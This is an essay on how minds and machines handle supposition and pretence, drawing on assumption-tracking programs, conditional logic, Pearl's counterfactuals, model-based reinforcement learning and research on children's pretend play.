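The system stores the fact that her colleague Tom takes the ferry. It also has rules that either a closed bridge or a football match fills the ferry, that a full ferry makes Tom late, and that she arrives on time if she drives across the bridge. It then attaches the following sets.

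| Conclusion | Why it follows | Sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tom takes the ferry | Known fact | { } |
| The ferry is full | From A, or from B | {A}, {B} |
| Tom is late | The ferry is full and Tom takes it | {A}, {B} |
| She is on time | From C | {C} |
| She arrives before Tom | She is on time and Tom is late | {B, C} |

The empty set in the first row means that the fact holds whatever the planner assumes. The system labels the last row by combining the set for her being on time with each set for Tom's being late, which gives {A, C} and {B, C}. It rules out {A, C}, because nobody can drive across a closed bridge, and keeps {B, C}. It also discards sets that are larger than necessary. If the planner learned for certain that Tom had overslept and would be late, the row for his being late would contain only the empty set, and her arriving before him would depend on C alone.

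The labels in the table record what each conclusion depends on, not what the driver believes. The closure has the label {A} whether she heard about it on the radio or is only planning for winter. To answer questions about today, the program has to select the assumptions it accepts, and it treats only the conclusions that follow from them as actual. If it accepts only C, it reports that she will be on time but not that the ferry is full. If she then hears about the match, the program adds B, and the full ferry and her early arrival both hold without further inference. She can still plan with A at the same time.

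Carry-over occurs if the program finds "the ferry is full" in its memory and reports it without comparing its label with the accepted assumptions. A missing dependency is more serious. If a rule uses A but fails to record it, "the ferry is full" is labeled with the empty set and so holds in every situation, including the actual one. The method can also require a lot of computation, because each new assumption doubles the number of possible sets. Three assumptions give eight, and twenty give more than a million. The system keeps only the smallest sets it needs, but in bad cases there are still a great many.

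### Whether supposing needs a state of its own

Peter Langland-Hassan argues that pretending requires only ordinary beliefs and desires, not a separate store. On his 2012 account, as Sinhababu reports it, someone playing at a teddy bears' tea party believes that the game requires her to act as if the bears like tea, and she wants to do what it requires. She never has to represent simply that the bears like tea, so nothing contradicts her belief that they are stuffed toys. He later extended this approach to imagining. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person imagines that the moon is made of blue cheese by believing that it is possibly made of blue cheese.

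The planner's table makes this proposal easier to accept. "The ferry is full", with the label {A}, conveys the same information as a belief that the ferry is full if the bridge is closed. The driver could reason from the closure to Tom's late arrival through a series of such conditionals, and she would believe every one of them. They could come from general beliefs about bridges, crowds and ferries.

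Sinhababu objects that beliefs about how to act in a game do not explain daydreams and novels, which involve vivid scenes and little behaviour. Kind argues in *Why We Need Imagination* that Langland-Hassan's initial description of imagining is less neutral than he claims. Both objections matter less for supposing, which often involves no scene. But Langland-Hassan's reduction still needs a status mark, because a system that believes a conditional must avoid treating the "if" clause as something it believes. His account therefore puts the mark inside the content, using "if" or "possibly" where Leslie uses PRETEND.

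Susanna Schellenberg (2013) questions whether imagining and believing are separate. An actor deeply immersed in a role may partly lose her awareness that she is acting and come closer to regarding the story as true. Schellenberg concludes that imagining and believing are opposite ends of a continuum, with other states between them. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that a psychology that merges the two because of borderline cases is unlikely to explain much. Kind thinks the argument treats the typical effects of each state too rigidly.

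An immersed actor could also be in a mixed condition rather than an intermediate one. Her heart may race much as it would if the poison were real, while she keeps facing the audience and doesn't call an ambulance. The status mark would then fail for her emotions but work for the processes that choose her actions, and it could do so without coming in degrees. Schellenberg's argument would be stronger if immersion shifted all these effects together.

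Margherita Arcangeli argues that supposing is a distinct type of imagining, alongside the belief-like and sensory types. She compares it with acceptance, as when a lawyer takes her client's innocence as given for the trial. Kind does not count supposing as imagining. In her view, imagining is a skill that people can improve and sometimes find hard, while supposing is easy and has no limits. People can even suppose what they know to be impossible. Peterson (2017), in *On Supposing, Imagining, and Resisting*, mentions supposing that there are finitely many prime numbers. He reverses the usual classification by treating imagining as a type of supposing. On his view, both involve treating a content as if it were true, but imagining has extra constraints.

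If Peterson is right, one mark could serve for both supposition and imagination, and whether imagery and emotion occur would depend on which other processes are active. Arcangeli's view allows for a person who loses one ability and keeps the other. On any of these views, proof by contradiction is a problem for the Possible World Box. A mathematician supposes that there are finitely many primes in order to derive a contradiction, so her workspace has to allow the contradiction and trace it to that premise. De Kleer's system does this by recording which assumptions cannot hold together.

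### Whether understanding begins with believing

Each of these designs needs a default for content that has no mark. Spinoza's view, which Geach found attractive, implies that an unmarked thought carries assent. In *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert applied this view to how people process language, arguing that they accept a statement in the act of understanding it and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to Descartes, that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it.

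Gilbert illustrated the difference with two libraries. One puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction. The other tags only fiction, which saves work. If someone interrupts the librarian before a new novel is tagged, its status is unknown in the first library, but it looks like non-fiction in the second. Gilbert thought that the mind works like the second library, so interrupting people should lead them to believe false statements but not to reject true ones.

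Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990). They showed participants statements about words in a supposed Hopi vocabulary, such as "A monishna is a star", followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded and participants had to press a button. Later they were asked which statements had been true. The interruption hardly affected their memory for true statements, but they correctly identified only about a third of the false statements as false, down from a little over half without it.

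In a second experiment, reported in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave participants crime reports with the false statements marked in red. Some participants had to watch for a particular digit while they read. These distracted readers recommended about eleven years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about six when they made it look milder. For undistracted readers, the difference was about one year. Information that participants knew was marked as false influenced their decisions, as in carry-over.

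Later experiments suggest that these results depend on the materials. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in *Believe It or Not* (2005), noted that people learn almost nothing from hearing that a monishna is not a star. Some statements are informative when false. For example, most people would learn something from hearing that a man does *not* own a television. Interrupting people impaired their memory that a statement was false only when knowing it was false was uninformative. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people could reject false statements efficiently, even while doing another task, if they had relevant knowledge, which nobody could have about a monishna.

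Street and Richardson (2015) examined how the available answers affect people's judgments. Their participants watched interviews and judged repeatedly whether the speaker was lying. They leaned towards belief early on if they had to choose between "lie" and "truth", but not if they could say they were unsure. Nadarevic and Erdfelder, in *Spinoza's Error* (2013), tested the library comparison more directly. Participants read trivia statements from sources they knew to be always right, always wrong or right half the time. They remembered the sources of true and false statements equally well, and better than a group that learned about the sources only afterwards. Advance knowledge did not improve memory for the source that was right half the time. These results are consistent with the view that the mind tags truths as well as falsehoods.

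Gilbert's experiments show that people can lose track of a "false" label and then treat the statement as true. The later studies make it unlikely that understanding a statement always begins with believing it. None of these experiments tests supposition directly, because being told that a statement is false is different from agreeing to suppose it. The order may also matter, since the label in the Hopi experiment came after the statement, whereas "suppose" usually comes first and gives the listener time to prepare.

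### A mark needs something that reads it

A tag such as "supposed" is itself a representation, so something has to determine how the system treats it. Two route planners might both store a bridge closure in red. In one, the part that chooses today's route skips red entries. In the other, red means urgent, and the same part reads those entries first. Only the first planner treats the closure as a supposition, even though both mark it the same way.

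A stored instruction to skip red entries would not fix the second planner because, like the driver's stored sentence "that was only a supposition", it does nothing unless some process acts on it. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but wants the rule that leads to the conclusion written down as another premise. Achilles writes it down, and the Tortoise then asks for a rule that covers the longer list. However many rules Achilles writes down, a reasoner still has to draw the conclusion.

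In McCarthy's formal language of contexts, a statement that something is true in the context of a plan is itself made in some context, and a program can step outside any context into a wider one. The program works in one context at a time, and that context counts as actual if the program's answers and actions come from it, so McCarthy did not need an outermost context labelled "actual".

Nichols and Stich's equation of marks with boxes depends on how marks affect other processes. A mark that changes how those processes treat a thought functions as a separate store, and one that has no such effect is not a mark at all. But two designs that function alike can still fail differently. A fault in the connection between a store and the route-finder could cause every supposition to be treated as a belief at once, while tags and quotation marks can go missing one at a time. Since a status mark must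 affect other processes, an investigator cannot identify one just by detecting a pattern whenever the system supposes something. She also has to change the pattern and see whether the system then acts on the supposition as if it were a belief, for example by taking the ferry.

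## Reasoning inside a supposition and closing it afterwards

The driver supposes that the bridge is closed, reasons from that premise, and drops it when she has finished planning. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rules for each of these steps, and some of the rules give opposite answers to what seems to be the same question.

### Taking on the premise

Most accounts start from a footnote in the British philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes the footnote in full. Ramsey writes that two people arguing about whether *q* will happen if *p* does, when neither knows whether *p* will, are adding *p* "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about *q* on that basis. In what philosophers now call the *Ramsey test*, a person decides whether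 to accept "if *p*, then *q*" by hypothetically adding *p* to her beliefs and checking whether she then accepts *q*.

Ramsey meant this test for people who are in doubt about *p*. If *p* turns out false, he says, their degrees of belief in *q* given *p* are "rendered void". Someone who is already sure that *p* is false can only ask what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. But the driver often supposes the bridge is closed when she knows it is open. Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) extended the test to cover such cases.

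He imagined a true-or-false opinion survey with the statement "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." The simplest logical "if" makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. On that rule, anyone who is sure that the Chinese will stay out should tick "true", which is plainly bad reasoning. Another rule is to tick "true" only if the two halves are connected. But someone who thinks that the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever the Chinese do believes the statement without seeing any connection. The Ramsey test gives the right answer for both people. Adding Chinese entry to the first person's beliefs need not lead him to expect nuclear weapons, and adding it to the second person's gives her no reason to stop expecting them.

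In Stalnaker's version of the test, a person adds the premise to her beliefs, makes whatever changes she needs to keep them consistent without giving up the premise, and then considers whether the conclusion is true. If she already believes the premise, she has nothing to change. If she believes it is false, she has to suspend that belief and perhaps others, and logic alone does not determine which. For example, the driver may believe that the radio announces every closure and that it has announced none today. When she supposes that the bridge is closed, she has to suspend one or the other of these beliefs to stay consistent. Stalnaker advises choosing the change that preserves as much as possible of the correct description and explanation of the actual world, but he admits that this advice is vague and depends on context.

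Stalnaker used the same idea to say when a conditional is true. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. On his account, "if *p*, then *q*" is true if *q* is true in the world most like the actual one among those where *p* is true. So adding to a premise can undo a conclusion. For example, if someone struck this match, it would light, but if she had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it, it would not.

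Conditionals do not always chain together. If it snowed heavily, the bridge would be closed, and if the bridge were closed, the ferry would be full. Yet if it snowed heavily, the ferry might be nearly empty, because commuters would stay at home. A driver can therefore keep "if the bridge were closed, the ferry would be full" as a result of her planning, but she can't rely on it under every further assumption. In an assumption-tracking program such as de Kleer's, by contrast, whatever follows from one assumption still follows when the program adds a compatible one, so its rules have to list the exceptions.

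### Learning that Oswald did not shoot, or undoing the shot

Philosophers often illustrate two ways of supposing with a pair of sentences adapted from Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) points out in *Structural counterfactuals* that most people accept the first sentence and few accept the second. The premise seems to be the same in both, so the difference must come from what people hold fixed. In the first, they keep the fact that someone shot Kennedy, add that it wasn't Oswald, and conclude that it was someone else. In the second, they go back to before the shooting, take Oswald out, and let events run forward, which leaves open whether Kennedy is killed.

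People can suppose something *indicatively* or *subjunctively* (also called *counterfactually*). *Tenable conditionals* calls these supposing as actual and supposing as counterfactual. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes both as provisional changes of belief. When people suppose something indicatively, they ask what they would think if they learned it was true. When they suppose it counterfactually, they ask how things would be if it were true, as if a small miracle or an outside intervention had made it so. In the 1980s, database researchers drew a similar distinction between correcting a record when the world hasn't changed and updating it when the world has. If a clerk discovers that a bridge has been closed since Monday, Tuesday's traffic report should be corrected too, but if the bridge closes today, Tuesday's report stands.

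The difference between indicative and counterfactual supposition can be stated exactly in terms of probabilities. The standard model of indicative supposition is *conditioning*. To condition on *p*, a person rules out every possibility in which *p* is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The probability of *q* given *p* is therefore the probability of *p* and *q* together, divided by the probability of *p*. David Lewis introduced *imaging* for counterfactual supposition in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). To image on *p*, a person moves the probability of each possibility in which *p* is false to the most similar possibility in which *p* is true.

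Imagine someone who is almost sure that Oswald acted alone. She gives a probability of 0.98 that Oswald shot Kennedy with no backup, 0.01 that Oswald shot him while a second gunman stood ready in case he failed, and 0.01 that someone else shot him. The table shows what happens when she supposes that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy.

| Possibility | At the start | After conditioning | After imaging |
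|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald shot Kennedy, with no backup | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Oswald shot Kennedy, with a backup ready | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else shot Kennedy, and Oswald did not | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Oswald did not shoot, so the backup shot Kennedy | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Nobody shot Kennedy | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| **Total probability that someone shot Kennedy** | **1** | **1** | **0.02** |

Conditioning leaves only the third possibility, whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. So if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else certainly did. Imaging moves the probability of each possibility to the most similar course of events in which Oswald doesn't shoot. Where Oswald had no backup, Kennedy leaves Dallas unharmed, and this outcome gets the 0.98. Where he had a backup, the backup shoots Kennedy, and where someone else was the killer all along, nothing changes. Kennedy is killed only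 in these last two cases, which add up to 0.02, so if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would almost certainly have lived.

Conditioning and imaging both change the original probabilities as little as possible, but in different senses. Lewis illustrated this with three equally likely worlds, an example reported in *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017). The premise is true in the first two worlds, and the third is more like the second than the first. Conditioning gives the first two worlds a probability of one half each, because they were equally likely before and the premise gives no reason to favour either. Imaging moves the third world's probability to the second, the most similar world where the premise is true, so the first keeps its one third and the second rises to two thirds.

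Imaging can also handle a premise that a person is certain is false. If she gives zero probability to Oswald's innocence, conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. This matches Ramsey's remark that the question then loses its ordinary meaning. Imaging still gives an answer, and in the table it moves nearly all the probability to possibilities that had none at the start. But it depends on a judgement about which possibilities are most alike, and the method does not supply that judgement.

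The choice between indicative and counterfactual supposition also matters when a person is deciding what to do. Say the driver takes the ferry only when the bridge is closed. If she indicatively supposes that she takes the ferry today, she should infer that the bridge is probably closed, because that would explain her choice. But if she wants to know whether the ferry would be a pleasant change, she needs to suppose counterfactually that she takes it, since taking the ferry would not close the bridge. Decision theorists disagree about which kind people should use to compare options in general. Eva and colleagues see this as the central disagreement between evidential decision theory, which uses the indicative kind, and causal decision theory, which uses the counterfactual kind.

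### Working out what would have happened

Similarity to the actual world can be a poor guide to what would have happened. Most people would agree that if Richard Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. The philosopher Kit Fine argued in 1975 that a world in which Nixon pressed the button but someone had disconnected it, so that nothing happened, seems much more like ours than a world in ruins. The claim about Nixon is therefore false if its truth depends on what happens in the most similar world where he pressed the button.

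Pearl avoids this problem by starting from causes instead of resemblance. His model consists of equations, each of which describes how one quantity depends on others, together with background conditions that the model does not explain. To suppose that a quantity had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and leaves the other equations alone. Getting Nixon to press the button requires no change to the wiring, so the wiring stays as it was and the war starts. The answer to a counterfactual question then comes in three steps:

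1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for the supposed quantity with its supposed value.
3. *Prediction*: use the changed equations and the inferred background conditions to work out the rest.

Suppose a gardener knows that *Y* = 2*X* + *U*, where *Y* is a plant's growth in centimetres, *X* is the number of spoonfuls of fertiliser it gets, and *U* depends on everything else, such as soil and light. She gave one plant a single spoonful and it grew 5 cm. How much would it have grown without fertiliser?

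She first infers from the facts that *U* = 3, because 5 = 2 × 1 + *U*. She then sets *X* to 0 and keeps *U* at 3. The equation gives *Y* = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, so the plant would have grown 3 cm.

Now suppose a computer program does this calculation for her but records the answer, *Y* = 3, as the plant's actual growth, beside the true entry *X* = 1. When she later asks how much the plant would have grown with two spoonfuls, the program uses these entries to solve 3 = 2 × 1 + *U* and gets *U* = 1. It then answers 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 cm, when the right answer is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 cm.

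The program would have trouble finding this mistake by itself, because a plant could grow 3 cm with one spoonful and the record contains no contradiction once the 5 has gone. If the program had stored the whole supposition as fact, it would have answered the second question correctly. From *X* = 0 and *Y* = 3 it would recover *U* = 3 and answer 7 cm, although it would now wrongly report that the gardener had used no fertiliser. Storing a supposed result alongside an actual fact can therefore do more damage than storing the whole supposition.

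The calculation must use the actual facts even though its premise contradicts them, because *U* can be worked out only from the real pair, *X* = 1 and *Y* = 5. If the program had set *X* to 0 before working out *U*, it would have paired no fertiliser with 5 cm of growth, calculated *U* = 5 and shown the fertiliser as making no difference. Pearl notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to his definition in 1966. They had no operation for removing an equation, so they could not resolve the contradiction between the observation and the supposition.

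The answer still depends on the facts if one skips *U* and adds twice the change in fertiliser to the actual growth: 5 + 2 × (0 − 1) = 3. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small neural networks to solve problems of this form. Their paper, *Counterfactual reasoning*, shows that many counterfactual questions reduce to such a calculation on observed values.

Keeping *U* also distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary forecast. Suppose *U* averages zero over all the gardener's plants. She should then expect new plants without fertiliser to grow 0 cm on average, but this plant, in its good soil, would have grown 3 cm without it. Pearl gives a medical example. A trial can show how many patients recover with a treatment and how many recover without it. It can't directly show how many of the patients who recovered with the treatment would not have recovered without it, because no patient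 can go through the same illness both ways.

In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed another way to organise the calculation, the *twin network*, which has two copies of the model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. As the course notes *Beyond Interventions* explain, the copies share their background conditions because the question is about a different action in the same circumstances. The gardener's twin network would contain the actual *X* = 1 and *Y* = 5, a supposed *X* = 0 with its own unknown *Y*, and a single *U* connected to both copies of *Y*. The observed growth fixes *U*, which then fixes the supposed growth. The supposed values don't replace the actual ones, so 3 could be wrongly stored as the real growth only if someone moved it across afterwards.

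Another set of notes, *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, uses a firing squad in which one rifleman may shoot because he receives the order or because he is nervous. Suppose the officer gives the order half the time. Without it, this rifleman still fires one time in ten, while a second rifleman fires only on the order. Either shot is fatal. If the first rifleman has fired, would the prisoner have died had he not fired?

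The probability of an order followed by a shot was 0.5, and the probability of a shot from nerves alone was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given the shot, the probability that there was an order is therefore 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. In the supposed copy of the network, the first man does not fire, however nervous he was. Both copies share the same order, so the probability that the second man still fires and the prisoner dies is about 91%. Without the evidence from the shot, it would be only 50%.

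The example also combines the two ways of supposing. Inferring the order from the shot is conditioning on what actually happened, and the supposition then removes the first man's shot. Pearl shows that his procedure amounts to a version of imaging, as long as worlds with the same history count as equally similar and probability is divided among them in proportion to how likely they were beforehand. The procedure also gives 0.02 for the Oswald case. He grants that the evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. The procedure also assumes that the equations are right, so a person or machine with the wrong ones will keep every fact intact and still get the wrong answer.

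### What may leave a closed supposition

Logicians have a rule for closing a supposition, *conditional proof*. If assuming *p* allows someone to derive *q*, she may stop assuming *p* and conclude "if *p*, then *q*". The driver's planning fits the rule:

1. A closed bridge fills the ferry. (She believes this.)
2. The bridge is closed. (She supposes this.)
3. The ferry is full. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
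4. If the bridge is closed, the ferry is full. (She closes the supposition.)

After the fourth line, she may use the first and the fourth but not the second or third. The conclusion "the ferry is full" depended on a premise she has given up. The fourth line does not depend on that premise, because the premise is its "if" clause. But it still depends on the first line. If closed bridges don't fill ferries, the conditional has no support, even though she closed the supposition correctly.

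Suppose someone who believes a bridge is open reasons from the supposition that it is closed. Ordinary logic lets her use any of her beliefs inside the supposition, including the belief that the bridge is open. That belief contradicts her premise, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so she could prove that if the bridge is closed, the ferry can fly. Stalnaker found this fault in the simplest logical "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. A rule for closing suppositions is therefore useful only with a rule about which beliefs can be used inside them.

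Conditioning and imaging allow different beliefs into a supposition, so the conditionals they produce have different uses. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" would help a detective who finds that Oswald has an alibi. It would mislead a historian who wants to know whether better security around Oswald would have saved Kennedy. A system that stores this result as "no shot by Oswald → Kennedy shot anyway", without recording which kind of supposition it used, may give the historian the detective's answer even if it always treats the result as conditional.

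A conclusion reached inside a supposition can be kept without the "if" when it never depended on the premise. While planning for a closure, the driver may look up the timetable and find that the first ferry now sails at six. She can go on believing this, and the gardener can likewise keep *U* = 3, which she worked out from actual facts before changing anything. A supposition that leads to a contradiction also shows that its premise is false, which is how the proof about prime numbers ends. A system that discarded everything it found or worked out while supposing would avoid carry-over, but it would have to keep rediscovering conclusions it could have kept.

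A conditional can be worth keeping even for someone confident that its premise is false. In a 1986 postscript to his paper on imaging, Lewis adopts Frank Jackson's explanation of why people say things like "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass." The speaker thinks Fred won't study, but she adds the conditional for listeners who may disagree, or for her own use if she turns out to be wrong.

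If the driver later learns that the bridge really is closed, she can usually combine the news with her stored conditional and conclude that the ferry is full. But learning that something is true can bring more information than supposing it. Lewis, writing during Ronald Reagan's presidency, said that he could accept "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it", because a spy service able to install a president could also control the news. But if he learned that Reagan did work for the KGB, he would believe it, so he would have to give up the conditional rather than draw its conclusion. So a person who learns that a premise is true should check whether the way she learned it changes anything else that her conclusion relied on.

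### Learning from steps that never happened

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program, or agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Some agents also learn from trials that they only simulate. The origin of this approach is Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990 and 1991. After each real action, a simple Dyna agent does three things:

- It adjusts its *action value*, an estimate of how much reward to expect from taking that action in that situation.
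- It updates its model of the world with what the action led to.
- It simulates some further steps. For each one it picks a situation and an action from its past, takes the likely outcome from the model, and adjusts the action value as it would after a real step.

A delivery robot might lose one point for every minute on the road. It has an action value of −30 for heading to the bridge when the bridge is closed, because it has never tried this and underestimates the delay. Its model predicts it would have to turn back and lose 90 minutes. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards each new outcome, one simulated trip changes the value from −30 to −60. It should keep the new value, which will help it avoid the bridge the next time the bridge really is closed.

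Keeping this value is a form of conditional proof. An action value expresses a conditional: if the bridge is closed and the robot heads for it, the robot should expect to lose about an hour. The simulation assumed the "if" clause, and the robot keeps only the conditional. It must not record that it went to the bridge today and found it closed, because that was only an assumption.

What an agent learns from a simulation stays conditional only if the agent's values distinguish between situations that the simulation treats differently. Suppose a simpler robot has a single value for the bridge route, whether the bridge is open or closed. After simulating a closure many times, it would avoid the bridge even when it was open, although its record of real trips would still be accurate.

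More recent agents use neural networks for the model but keep the same division, in which the model learns from recorded experience and the simulated steps change how the agent acts. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, trains its model on its stored real experience. It then starts from stored situations, predicts about fifteen steps ahead and learns how to act from those predictions. Dreamer 4, from later the same year, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings of other players, practising only inside its model.

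An agent can even save its simulated steps, if it controls which of its parts learn from them. Michael Janner and colleagues' model-based policy optimisation (2019) stores real and simulated steps separately. The part of the agent that chooses actions learns mainly from the simulated steps, but the model that generates those steps learns only from the real ones. The method also keeps simulations short, because small errors in the model build up over many steps and make the learned action values less reliable.

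An agent can use real experience to correct a poor model, but only if it has kept that experience separate from its simulations. Suppose the delivery robot has found the bridge closed on one day out of ten, so its model gives a 10% chance of closure. It simulates 990 more days at that rate and adds them to its record by mistake. The record now has 100 closures in 1,000 days, which still gives 10%, so nothing looks wrong. Then the bridge shuts for repairs, and the robot finds it closed ten days in a row. Without the simulated days, the record would have 11 closures in 20 days, and the robot would estimate a 55% chance of closure. With them, it has 110 closures in 1,010 days, so the robot estimates a chance of about 11% and sets off for the bridge again.

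## How pretence guides action without belief

The driver stops supposing before she sets off, so the imagined closure never affects where she steers. A pretender, however, acts while still pretending. Philosophers usually explain an action by a desire and a belief. For example, a man walks to the fridge because he wants a beer and believes there is one inside. A child who tilts an empty teapot over a cup does not believe there is any tea, so something else has to explain why she tilts it, and why she does so over the cup rather than the floor.

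### What the tipped cup shows

Pretence guides action partly because pretenders reason about what is happening in the game. Two-year-olds did this at Leslie's tea party. *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* describes the procedure, in which the child pretends to fill two toy cups from a bottle with a drink she chooses. The experimenter tells her to watch, turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back beside the other. He then asks her to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Two-year-olds point to the cup he had turned over as the empty one.

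Both cups are actually empty throughout, so a child who considered only the facts would have no reason to pick one as the empty cup and would find no full one. To answer as she does, she has to combine the pretend premise that both cups contain juice with what she has just watched and her knowledge that upturned cups spill.

The child pretends that the upturned cup is empty, and it really is. Pretended content can therefore be true, so a system could not identify its pretences by checking which of its contents conflict with the facts. The child can conclude that the cup is empty by looking into it or by following the story, but only the story gives her a reason to refill it and leave the other cup alone.

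A child might pass the task more simply, by calling any cup empty once someone has turned it over. She would still be applying what she knows about real cups to a game, but she would not need to keep a story in mind. The task also does not show why children start pouring, because the experimenter asks them to point.

### Wanting to behave as if

Nichols and Stich explain pretend actions with ordinary beliefs and desires. The Possible World Box gives the pretender a conditional belief, for example that if she were a train, she would jerk along and chug. She also has a real desire to behave somewhat as a train would. This belief and desire lead her to chug around the room, just as a belief and a desire can lead someone to go to the fridge, so she doesn't have to believe that she is a train.

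Someone pretending to be a train wants to behave only somewhat like one, so the theory can explain why pretenders hold back. Nichols and Stich asked students to pretend that they were home alone at night and heard a suspicious noise in the basement. One student reached for the phone and touched the 9-1-1 buttons without pressing them, because she did not want the police to come. Children who make mud pies pretend to eat them but rarely swallow any mud.

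Gregory Currie gives imagining a larger role by proposing that people can have imaginary desires as well as imaginary beliefs. A child might lift the mud to her mouth because, in imagination, she wants some pie. Nichols and Stich object that if imaginary beliefs and desires worked like real ones, she would eat the mud. They also asked students to pretend to be a dead cat, and one held her arms up stiffly to imitate rigor mortis, but a dead cat has no desires for her to imagine having. Currie could answer the first objection by adding a real desire not to eat mud, as Nichols and Stich do themselves. The dead cat is harder for him to explain, though it shows only that some pretending needs no imaginary desires.

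### Imagining as a direct cause

The philosopher David Velleman argued in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000) that imagining can motivate action in the same way as belief. His main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant. The child imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears, then waits to see how he feels like behaving. Velleman thought play would be too calculating if the child instead worked out what elephants do and copied it. He concluded that a state is a belief because the mind regulates it to match the truth, not because of its effects on behaviour.

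O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, agrees that a child pretending to be an elephant acts on what he imagines, but denies that imagining is enough to make him act. A child can daydream about crossing the plains of Africa as an elephant without moving. To drink from a pretend pail, he has to let his arm stand for a trunk and a chair stand for the pail. He must also believe that he has an arm, that there is a chair in front of him and that he can reach it. Without these beliefs, imagining a trunk and a pail would not lead him to hang his arm over the chair.

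Velleman might reply that the child's imagining is already about the real objects, because the child imagines *of his own arm* that it is a trunk. O'Brien answers that believing such a thing would have very different effects. If she came to believe that she was an elephant, she would look for ways to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed. Imagining it gives her no inclination to do any of this.

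Other cases are hard for Nichols and Stich's account to explain. In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Van Leeuwen describes pretending to be a student who gets a bad grade and shoots the professor with a pen. Their account requires him to believe that he would or might shoot a professor who gave him a bad grade, but he says he has never believed that. Nichols and Stich had encountered the same problem in their own study, when a student playing a waiter pretended to cut off a diner's head, then assured them that in real life he would never be so careless with a sword.

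*Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to a later paper by Van Leeuwen, accepts this objection but proposes a different belief-like state. A reader can believe that, in the stories, Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Players can similarly keep track of what is true in their game. The game's rules let them add events that would never follow from its premise. The waiter can then act on what has happened in the game, regardless of what he thinks he would do in a real restaurant.

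This repair weakens the connection between pretending and counterfactual reasoning, a point conceded in the reply. The driver who supposes that the bridge is closed needs to find out what would follow. Her son, who is only pretending, can decide that a sea monster closed it and that the toy cars can fly. If one system handles both, it needs a way to distinguish conclusions reached by reasoning from those made up for fun.

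Van Leeuwen thinks that imaginings can guide action directly, but only when beliefs permit it. He recalls a game from third grade in which he and his friend Chris were heroes with sticks for swords. Chris called from a field of mud that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to free himself by magic. When Chris answered that he was *really* stuck, Van Leeuwen ignored the imaginary monsters and went to pull him out. He had believed all along that they were two boys in a muddy field, and he acted on what he imagined only because he believed they were playing.

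Van Leeuwen argues that beliefs can guide action in any setting, while imaginings guide it only in settings that the person's beliefs identify as suitable. He supports this with a regress argument. If a boy only imagined that he was playing, that imagining would need a suitable setting before it could affect what he did, and another mental state would have to represent that setting. People are finite, so the series has to end with a state that can guide action in every setting, which is a belief.

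The dispute continues. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that recent attempts to show that imagining motivates by itself all rely on beliefs at some point. It offers a new account of motivation, in which a person acts when she wants to achieve a goal and is certain enough that some action will achieve it. This certainty can be a feeling, so a child could swing a ruler at a pillow because she feels sure this will kill the monster, without believing that it will. We probably couldn't tell from her behaviour whether she has such a feeling or a belief about what counts as killing a monster in the game. On either account, she also needs to know where the pillow is.

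### A troll who has never heard of kangaroos

Van Leeuwen's pretender believes that he is playing, but a young child may not understand what makes something play. As Lillard (2001) explains, perhaps the most important part of understanding other people is understanding that minds represent the world. Adults apply this to pretending by assuming that a pretender has in mind the thing she is pretending to be.

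In experiments she began publishing in 1993, Lillard told children about Moe, a troll who was hopping like a kangaroo. Moe came from a land without kangaroos and did not know what a kangaroo was. When she asked whether he was pretending to be one, most of the children said yes, even though they could pass a standard test of understanding false beliefs. They seemed to think that pretending to be a kangaroo just means acting like one.

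This fits Nichols and Stich's view that a child can pretend without a concept of pretending. On Leslie's theory, children have that concept from the start, so his defenders have to explain the answers about Moe. They can say that the question requires a difficult inference from what Moe doesn't know to what he can't be pretending. A child might understand that pretenders have something in mind without having worked out what they need to know in order to pretend. She might also take "pretending to be a kangaroo" to mean "acting like a kangaroo", as adults sometimes do.

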